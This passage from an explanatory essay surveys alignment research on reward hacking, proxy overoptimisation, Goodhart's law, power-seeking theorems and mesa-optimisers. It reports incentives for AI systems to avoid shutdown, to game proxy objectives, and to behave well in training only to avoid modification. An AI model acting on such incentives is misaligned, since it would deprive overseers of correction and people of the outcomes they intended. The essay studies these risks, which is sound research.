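| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so the correct behaviour was to defect. Cooperation was the failure, because the agent was giving up current reward to improve the state it would meet next.

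Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The measure of performance stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed. A learner that had been cooperating tended to be in a favourable state when the learners were compared, so it was more likely to be copied. Selection therefore favoured behaviour that improved later rewards, even though each learner's own updates were based only on immediate reward.

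Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, failed without any selection of this kind. It too was set to consider only the current round, but this was evidently not enough to make it behave that way, since in three runs out of five the agent went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly received 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection or better, although switching to defection would have earned more in any given round.

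As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefited from each investment. This "context swapping" reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and they were compared after every step.

The remedy worked less well in a simulation of news recommendation. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and made them more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and changed their interests faster and further. Typically, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused less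 change than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit its effect on users.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that a system doesn't need to plan, or even represent the future, to change its surroundings in ways that raise its score. They point out that they built the shift into the simulation, so the results aren't evidence of how often real recommenders do this. The results aren't evidence of learned optimisers either, because the recommender was a one-layer network and, in most of the experiments, the selection process outside the learners exploited the shift. A system that could plan might find such opportunities by itself, and a language model whose outputs return as later inputs has at least the necessary feedback loop.

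### Why many objectives favour keeping options open

The changes described so far are each specific to one objective, such as dust for a robot that counts sweeps or cooperation for an agent playing against itself. Other changes would be useful for a great many objectives. A robot whose objective is to sweep floors, carry parcels or find red objects will generally do better with a charged battery than with an empty one, and worse if somebody switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, stated in 2012, is that certain intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are the usual examples.

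The dust-scattering robot shows how such an incentive can come from an objective that looks harmless. If someone switches it off after ten minutes, it misses out on 235 of the 245 points it could have earned that day. A robot whose objective is to have ten clean floors at the end of the day has already finished by then, so switching it off doesn't affect whether it meets that objective unless more dust arrives.

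Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the general idea into mathematics. They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, where the average covers many possible reward functions. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, when each step counts γ times as much as the step before it. Then

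POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into roughly an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, or 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it can choose from n states, all within one step, its power is n/(n + 1), the same formula as for the best of n random plans. Each extra option increases the agent's power by less than the previous one did.

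A counting argument then links the options an action leaves open to how often that action is best. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either an apple or a cherry. Any three different values, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so the best policy in four cases out of six is to go right and stay alive. With 999 alternatives to death, dying would be best in only one case in a thousand.

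Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this argument. When the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, and certain further conditions hold, at least as many reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. They also prove that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes. Since shutdown is a single outcome with no way out, most reward functions lead these agents to avoid it when there are enough alternatives.

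These results depend on demanding assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it follows an optimal policy. The available outcomes also have to match up in the right way. "Most reward functions" means most of the versions produced by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. The result about shutdown also depends on a long time horizon. In one example with random rewards, an agent that considers only the next state is equally likely to prefer the branch with more options and the branch with fewer.

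Ending up among many alternatives also does not always mean seeking power. For example, a one-way street might have four parking places, each with a random reward. A patient driver at the first place can still reach all four and so has the most power, 4/5. But in three cases out of four the best place is further along, and the optimal policy is to drive on and give up the places behind. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments seeking power would be a detour for most reward functions.

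Keeping options open can be harmless or even welcome. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possibilities. The paper presents the accumulation of resources at other agents' expense as a conjecture, and acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking policies would disempower others. Its theorems support a tendency to avoid being switched off much more directly than a tendency to take over.

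### From optimal policies to trained networks

A trained network is seldom optimal, and nobody draws its objective at random. Turner and Tadepalli tried to remove the need for optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if every setting that leads it to one set of outcomes, such as death, can be changed to one that leads it to the other set, such as the two fruits. If there are n such changes, and they all give different results, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first.

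This covers far more than perfect optimisers. One of the paper's examples is a procedure whose setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. It sends Pac-Man to his death if the setting is 1 and keeps him alive otherwise. The procedure optimises nothing, but it qualifies because five of its six settings lead to survival. Even choosing an ending at random qualifies, since Pac-Man stays alive in two of the three endings. A procedure that always picks death, whatever its setting, does not qualify.

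Even a random choice among endings "tends to seek power" under Turner and Tadepalli's definition, so the phrase doesn't by itself imply a persistent effort to gain control. The definition also applies to the training process, which designers can retarget by pointing it at different goals. The tendency is a count over the ways they might do so. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. But the theorem gives no probability for the setting that designers actually use, and in the Pac-Man example one setting always leads to Pac-Man's death.

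The second limitation, which is harder to remove, is that the real reward function is unlike a random draw, because designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues recognise this, but add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A learned optimiser's objective may also differ from the reward. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training without ensuring that the network will maximise reward in new conditions.

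Training rules out most candidate objectives, so the learned one can't be treated as a random draw from all of them, even though nobody chooses it. In the red-door maze, shuffling the rewards would usually produce an objective such as reaching some arbitrary square. An agent with that objective would have scored badly, and training would have changed it. "Reach something red" survived because it fitted the training data. The theorems count both kinds of objective, so what holds for most objectives may not hold for most of those that training could produce. The earlier counting argument for pseudo-alignment has the same weakness.

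The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained case against relying on these results. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. It considers both of the theorems above and others by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Krakovna and Kramár. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to other defences of the thesis. It concludes that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity.

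The weak version, that having more options helps with many objectives, is close to common sense, and the theorems make it precise in some environments. The strong version is true only if a system would pursue those options even when doing so takes a lot of time or resources, is risky, or goes against its training, and would pursue them far enough to take control away from people. Some objectives encourage this more than others. For example, an agent that earns points for every sweep has a continuing reason to stay switched on, while an agent that only has to reach one red object no longer has that reason once it gets there.

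The dust-scattering robot would lose 235 points if somebody switched it off after ten minutes, so it has an incentive to prevent this. To act on that incentive, it would also have to predict the shutdown, plan far enough ahead for the loss to matter, and have some way of preventing it. A robot that can only sweep and scatter dust has no way to prevent the shutdown, so it would lose the points.

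## Why extreme actions depart from the intended goal

Hubinger and colleagues describe another cleaning robot, which has learned to maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so the robot cleans well and gets a good score. At runtime it comes across a potted plant. Vacuuming up the soil fills the bag faster than cleaning any floor, so the robot does that and leaves the floor dirty.

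Some invented figures show how this happens:

| Option | Dust collected per minute | Effect on the home |
|---|---|---|
| Hall floor | 2 g | Slightly cleaner |
| Kitchen floor | 4 g | Cleaner |
| Old rug | 6 g | Much cleaner |
| Potted plant | 300 g | No cleaner, and the plant dies |

The owner and the robot would rank the two floors and the rug in the same order, because the dirtiest surface yields the most dust and benefits most from cleaning. An engineer who tested the robot on a hundred floors would find the same agreement every time. But the robot picks whichever option scores highest, and an option that scores 50 times as much as the rug probably does so in some unusual way. A wider search finds better ways of cleaning and also better ways of collecting dust without cleaning, and the robot's objective does not distinguish between them.

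Training might favour an objective like this because checking how full the bag is takes far less computation than working out what the owner would think of the room. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that more complex environments offer more proxies to choose from, and that a good proxy saves more runtime computation in them.

A full bag normally comes from cleaning the floor, so a designer might reward it a little as a sign of progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how badly this can turn out. In its main example, reaching the terminal goal, which is what the designer cares about, earns a large reward of M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. By staying at an instrumental goal, which matters only as a step towards the terminal goal, the agent can collect an average proxy reward of M/20 per step. If M is 100 and each trip to the terminal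 goal takes 1,000 steps, going there earns an average of 0.1 per step and staying put earns 5. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never reaches the terminal goal.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is now "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

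Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, so it affects any inexact measure. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the options with the highest measurements tend to have both a high true value and a positive error, so their true value is lower than measured.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The assumed relationship may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The relationship may also change at some boundary, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Above that speed, its readings no longer predict wind damage as they did before.

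Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Test scores usually correlate with learning, but a teacher who alters the scores doesn't increase learning. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals, as in the possibly legendary story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The potted plant example is both extremal and causal. It is extremal because collecting more dust stops corresponding to a cleaner floor once the robot moves from floors to soil, and causal because the robot fills its bag without cleaning the floor. A learned optimiser that behaved well in training only to avoid modification would be an adversarial case, since it would be exploiting the measure its designers use for selection.

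*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A designer with enough data can correct for regressional errors by estimating the noise in the measure. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they occur outside the range of the data, as when the designer has data about floors but the system acts on soil.

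All four variants explain why a proxy diverges from a goal, but none of them implies that the result is very bad. In the potted plant example, the owner loses only a plant. True value keeps falling as the score rises only if raising the score comes at the expense of something people value.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which extreme actions depart from the intended goal. A person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person can change the world only through a robot, and gives it a proxy objective that includes some of the attributes and omits the rest. The robot then changes the world to raise the proxy score until it reaches the maximum, or indefinitely if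 there is no maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final. They note that this final state isn't necessarily bad.

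Harm without limit requires two conditions:

1. For any level of utility u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction arrives at a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
2. The minimum of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

When both conditions hold, true utility eventually falls to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever route the robot takes. Since u can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this guarantee holds only when the sets are compact.

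In this model, utility stops falling once the omitted attributes reach their minimums, which are fixed in any one world. How bad the outcome gets in a particular world therefore depends on how far those attributes can fall. "Arbitrarily low" describes the whole family of possible worlds, because for any level of utility there is some minimum low enough to bring a world down to it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which start at 2 each, while diversity and well-being start at 6 each, so utility is 16. The system can first use its spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each, which brings utility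 to 19.5. After that, it can raise the proxy further only by reducing diversity or well-being. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are 7.07 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and utility is 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Utility rises and then falls below its starting point, as the model predicts. But the loss is less than 2, and it can't be unlimited in this example. The constraint on the sum of squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10, so utility could not go below −20 even if the system were minimising it.

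### The same proxy with two kinds of utility

A smaller example shows what determines the size of the loss. Two attributes, a and b, can't be negative and can add up to at most 10. Both start at 2, and the proxy rewards only a. The robot first raises a to 8 using spare resources, and after that it can increase a only by reducing b.

| a | b | ln a + ln b | √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.83 |
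| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 9.999999 | 0.000001 | −11.51 | 3.16 |

If true utility is the sum of the logarithms, it falls without bound as b approaches zero. If it is the sum of the square roots, it ends at 3.16, higher than it started. The robot, its actions, the proxy and the resources are the same in both cases.

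The columns differ because the logarithm makes running out of b infinitely bad, while the square root makes it a finite loss that the gain in a more than offsets. Both columns have diminishing returns, since each extra unit of a adds less than the one before and each unit taken from b subtracts more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that diminishing returns are enough for compactness, given some further conditions, but they let attributes fall indefinitely, whereas b here cannot fall below zero.

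Which column is more realistic depends on what b stands for. No amount of a would make up for losing b if b is breathable air, but the square root seems more realistic if b is the number of potted plants in a house. Even for air, "infinitely bad" is a strong claim, because someone whose utility was ln a + ln b would turn down any gamble with the slightest chance of b = 0, whatever the prize.

Whether the loss is unlimited also depends on the scale used to measure it. The product a × b and the sum log a + log b rank every state in the same order, so a person using either measure would make the same choices between outcomes that are certain. But the product starts at 4 and can't fall below 0, while the sum has no lower limit. Anyone who claims the loss is unlimited therefore has to defend a particular way of measuring how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as the order of the outcomes.

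### Is compactness the right condition?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that maximising a proxy often goes wrong, but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why.

Requiring the sets of states to be compact is too weak because the attributes' minimum values may still limit the loss. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The sets of states are compact, but a robot that starts at x = y = 2 and maximises only x ends with y at zero and a utility of about 4.25, up from 4. This is the logarithm example in another form. Writing a for 2ˣ and b for 2ʸ turns the limit into a + b ≤ 20 and makes utility the sum of two logarithms. The only important difference is that b can't fall below 1, which turns an unlimited loss into a small gain.

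Compactness is too strong an assumption because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Functions without limits also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty. Neth replaces x + y with a function that ranks the states in the same order but only takes values between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the robot still ends up in the same corner, far from the best state. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy can go wrong even when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be.

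Neth suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

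In the square-root example, the best state is a = b = 5, with a utility of 4.47, so Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance fails because the robot raises utility from 2.83 to 3.16. If both attributes started at 3 instead, Actual Balance would hold, because utility would start at 3.46 and eventually fall to 3.16. Maximising a proxy is therefore riskier when the world is already going fairly well, while maximising even a crude one might improve a bad situation.

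Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for an argument about harm, because it compares the outcome with the present and requires only that states can be ranked from better to worse. It does not support the claim that harm is unlimited, since a world could satisfy it and end up only slightly worse. Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, also cover only the long run and do not show how soon the decline begins.

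Both versions assume that every attribute competes for the same resources. If taking down the curtains would not help the robot collect dust, it has no reason to touch them. The assumption becomes more plausible as a system finds more ways to turn one thing into another, so the model is more worrying for a system that can run factories than for one that can only vacuum.

Neither version depends on who chose the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person gives the robot its proxy, but the same reasoning applies to a learned objective that omits something the designers care about. They also show that the robot can do better if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged or if people keep revising the proxy. However, nobody wrote the learned objective, and it may be hard to revise.

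*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with formalising the intuition that omitting some of what people care about can be catastrophic when a system uses resources optimally. But it notes that neither they nor the other researchers it discusses on Goodhart's law tried to establish which models would be informative about human extinction. A model with two attributes and a resource limit can show that a conclusion is consistent, but not that the real world resembles the model.

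### When the proxy is right on average

The resource model has no noise, so the robot gets exactly what it aims for, and the problem comes from what the proxy omits. A proxy can also include everything that matters but contain errors. If V is the true value of an option and X is the error, the option's score is S = V + X.

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed (on the familiar bell curve), with averages of zero and equal variances. When an option has a high score, nothing indicates whether value or error is responsible, so on average each contributes half. An option that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which with averages of zero is

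E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the error has three times the variance of the value, on average only a quarter of the score reflects actual value. The expected value still rises with the score, so a system that searches harder does better, though less well than its scores indicate.

Selecting options with higher scores can stop yielding better options if extreme errors in the scores are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a system that accepts only options scoring above a rising threshold, where each score is the option's true value plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, the value has sufficiently lighter tails and the two are independent, the expected value of the accepted options approaches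 the average of all options as the threshold rises. (Their proof also requires a technical condition slightly stronger than heavy tails.) If the error's tails are light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

In a small example, half the options are worth 0 and half are worth 10. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, and the light-tailed error exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ.

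| Minimum score | Average value with heavy-tailed error | Average value with light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

To score at least 20, an option worth 10 needs an error of at least 10, which has a probability of 1/100 in the heavy-tailed case. A worthless option needs an error of at least 20, which has a probability of 1/400. Four valuable options therefore pass for every worthless one, and the average value of the options that pass is 8. To score at least 1,000, valuable and worthless options need errors of at least 990 and 1,000 respectively, which are almost equally likely, so being worth 10 hardly helps. With the light-tailed error, an option that needs 10 points less error is always about 22,000 times as likely to pass.

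In the heavy-tailed case, moderate selection nearly doubles the average value, and extreme selection loses almost all of that gain. The average never drops below 5, the average for a random choice. Heavy-tailed error therefore removes the benefit of searching but doesn't cause unlimited harm by itself. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* states that utility does not go to minus infinity under its independence assumption. It compares its use of "catastrophic" to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task completely forgets an old one but does not do much worse than chance on it.

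Whether a random choice is harmless depends on the options. A random reply from a polite chatbot is dull, but a system that controls a power grid could cause a disaster by making random changes, and it would keep making changes even after it had effectively lost all guidance from its score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Over-optimising can be harmful compared with optimising less, or compared with not optimising at all. In the table, raising the threshold from 11 to 1,000 is harmful compared with stopping at 11, but not compared with not selecting at all. Only harm in the second sense could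 support the claim that a learned optimiser makes the world worse.

Kwa and colleagues also show that a system doesn't have to change much to reach this point. They measure change by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that a new policy and an old one give to the same outputs. If a policy gives an answer with a score of ten million once in every million replies, and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by ten. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the old one. Its true value is then generally about the same as before, because its behaviour has barely changed. Developers often limit KL divergence as a safeguard, and this result shows why that can fail to produce any benefit.

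These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first, that value has lighter tails than error, may be false in some domains. Financial returns, for example, are themselves heavy-tailed. The second is that value and error are independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example where this fails because only options of roughly average value are subject to error. The errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, but the highest scores all go to these ordinary options, so expected value stops growing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

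The resource model is an extreme case of dependence. Beyond a certain point in this model, the robot can raise its score only by lowering b, so high scores indicate low value instead of merely being uninformative about it. The argument needs a trade-off of this kind to show that the result is serious harm and not just a lost benefit.

### What happened when researchers optimised a proxy

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Developers commonly refine these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model's scores are a proxy for what people like, and the language model then learns to produce replies that score highly.

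Repeatedly checking the proxy against real people would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

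The researchers optimised for the proxy score using reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n searches at runtime without changing the weights, so it is close to what a learned optimiser would do, except that engineers wrote the search and chose the objective.

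In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, using the square root of the KL divergence from the original model as the distance d:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they wear off, and both depend on the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The other curve declines more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

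Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, so it does more than fit the data used to choose it. But even 60,000 samples produce only a modest KL divergence, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 samples, then under the formula it would return to its starting level at about 50 billion. Both formulas also imply that scores keep falling forever beyond that point, but nobody has tested this.

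Larger proxy models and more training data both led to better gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is some evidence that more capable systems do not automatically exploit a flawed objective more, but it comes from only two model sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation.

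If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score should have kept rising with the proxy score. Because it declined, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

Heavy-tailed error was an obvious possible explanation, and Kwa and colleagues looked for it in two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The score distributions were mostly close to normal, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely finds extremes, they also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. The chatbot was so unlikely to produce the highest-scoring string they found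 that raising its probability to 1% would have required a KL divergence of about 13, more than in the 60,000-sample experiment, and would have raised the average score by less than 0.03.

So the reward models appeared to have light tails, in which case independent errors would not have made the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely fell because error and value were not independent. Replies that exploit the proxy's errors may have features that people (or the gold model) dislike. They acknowledge that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that the models Gao and colleagues used might have had them even if these two did not. Kwa and colleagues didn't repeat the original experiment, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

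In all of these experiments, the harm was worse replies, as judged by another network. The language models had no way to take resources from anything people value, so the experiments could not test the trade-off that the resource model depends on. They do show that a search at runtime, with fixed weights and a proxy that was accurate for ordinary replies, can continue past the point where it helps.

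## Whether the danger requires internal search

The system in the best-of-n experiments certainly searched, because engineers wrote the search, but a trained network might not. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally, so whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not the results it gets. A network that reliably brings about some outcome by following learned rules is therefore not an optimiser, even if it does great damage. The argument doesn't cover such a network if the danger depends on search, but if the danger can arise without search, the first premise is stricter than necessary.

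### Selecting and steering

Demski responded to the 2019 definition with *Selection vs Control*, which separates two things people call optimisation. Selection means scoring candidates and keeping the best. A selection process loses nothing by trying a bad candidate, because only the final choice counts. Control means steering the world as events unfold. A heat-seeking rocket, for example, can't go back and try another path, and each turn it makes affects which turns are still possible. The player with two levers is also a controller on this view, because every pull has a real payout as well as providing information.

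Demski's examples range from a bottle cap to a chess program. A bottle cap cannot sense or act. A thermostat measures and corrects the temperature, and most thermostats store the target temperature somewhere, but they never compare possible actions. A guided rocket may also keep a simple model of where its target is. It probably calculates its course from a formula, though Demski is unsure about real rockets. A chess program steers a game towards a win by examining many moves at each turn.

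The 2019 definition includes the chess program and leaves out the other three. Demski accepts that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but points out that the definition also excludes much more powerful systems. The best known way to build a strong controller is to put a search inside it, as in the chess program, but he suspects that systems start to resemble agents before they contain a search.

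In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, instead draws the line according to where the search takes place. He gives the example of finding the rock in a pile that comes closest to a reference weight without going over. One way is to compare the rocks one by one on a balance. Another is to weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons on the numbers. The balance is more reliable because nobody can mistype a weight. But the spreadsheet can also be used to answer questions that nobody had thought of when they filled it in, such as which rocks add up to ten kilograms.

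If a thermostat and a planning program each have to warm a room to 20 degrees with a window open, the thermostat keeps the heater on while the room is cold and needs no information about the window. A planner whose model assumes a closed window might schedule twenty minutes of heating and leave the room cold. But if the heater breaks, the thermostat can only keep switching it on, while a planner with a good enough model might close the window or light the stove. Search can choose bad actions when the model is wrong, but it can also find useful ones in situations for which the system has no rule.

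### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system without reference to its inner workings. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes everything involved, so when a house is being built, Flint would count the builders, the bricks and the building site together. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it back up and the house still gets built.

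Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, its guesses are 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and so on towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the current guess with 1.8, the next two guesses are 1.354 and 1.399, again approaching 1.414. A small negative guess leads to −1.414 and a guess of zero never moves, so Flint's claim that any starting number will do isn't quite right. These exceptions illustrate his more important point that every such system has limits beyond which it no longer moves towards its target.

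| System | Compares candidates? | Steers? | Returns to its target after a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No, spilled water stays spilled |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes, if the heater is strong enough |
| Guided rocket | Probably not | Yes | Yes, while it can sense the target |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within the game | Yes, against a weak enough opponent |

The definition is broad enough to include a tree and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though it excludes an image classifier. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, objected that "optimisation risks" would then include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies. She thought the definition left out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Wentworth objected that a program that solves for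 the best answer algebraically, in one go, seems to optimise even though it has no path along which anyone could disturb it.

But Flint's definition allows for degrees. A ball rolling into a valley stops at the first barrier, while a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Shah inferred that as AI systems become able to do more tasks, they also withstand more kinds of disturbance, which may include someone trying to switch them off. If such a system had the wrong target, it would be hard to correct whether or not it searched internally.

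### A lander with learned rules

Matthew Barnett, who wrote a series of posts on this question, offered an example of a system that goes wrong competently without any search. Suppose that designers train a program to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad between two flags, and that they happen to paint every pad red. The program might learn three rules:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
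|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

After training, the lander is faced with a blue pad and a red crater, and it flies smoothly to the crater. It doesn't compare alternatives or score plans, so it isn't an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but it fails in the same way as the agent in the maze with red doors.

Three thruster rules are unlikely to cause a disaster, but Barnett answered that the same structure could be far more capable. An agent could recognise which of many situations it was in and run an elaborate routine for each, including ones that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of these routines would search, but the fault would lie in the outer rules that decide which routine to run, and those would still be a list of cases.

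Hubinger replied that this was just optimisation with an objective that changes from case to case, which seemed quite natural to him. He also thought, though he was very uncertain, that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would require optimisation. Barnett thought the first reply was too broad, because it would also apply to a pocket calculator. Anyone can describe a calculator as maximising the probability of whatever its program outputs, but that description adds nothing to what they could learn from the program.

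Others pressed the point about routes to Paris, arguing that if the dangerous abilities come from routines that search, the example hardly shows that search is unnecessary. They also argued that if long lists of rules worked as well as search, it would be odd that humans evolved to search. Barnett replied that he had claimed only that the misalignment didn't come from a search with the wrong objective. Shah agreed with him that powerful agents might mostly follow rules, but noted that people with other intuitions weren't persuaded.

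If a boulder stood between the lander and the crater, the three rules would fly the lander into the boulder. The lander example shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong target without search in situations its rules cover. It doesn't show that rules alone would get a system past obstacles they don't cover, and a catastrophe would probably require that kind of competence.

The dispute also matters in practice, because an engineer who believes that a network contains an explicit objective might try to find and read it. In the lander, the engineer would find only the three rules.

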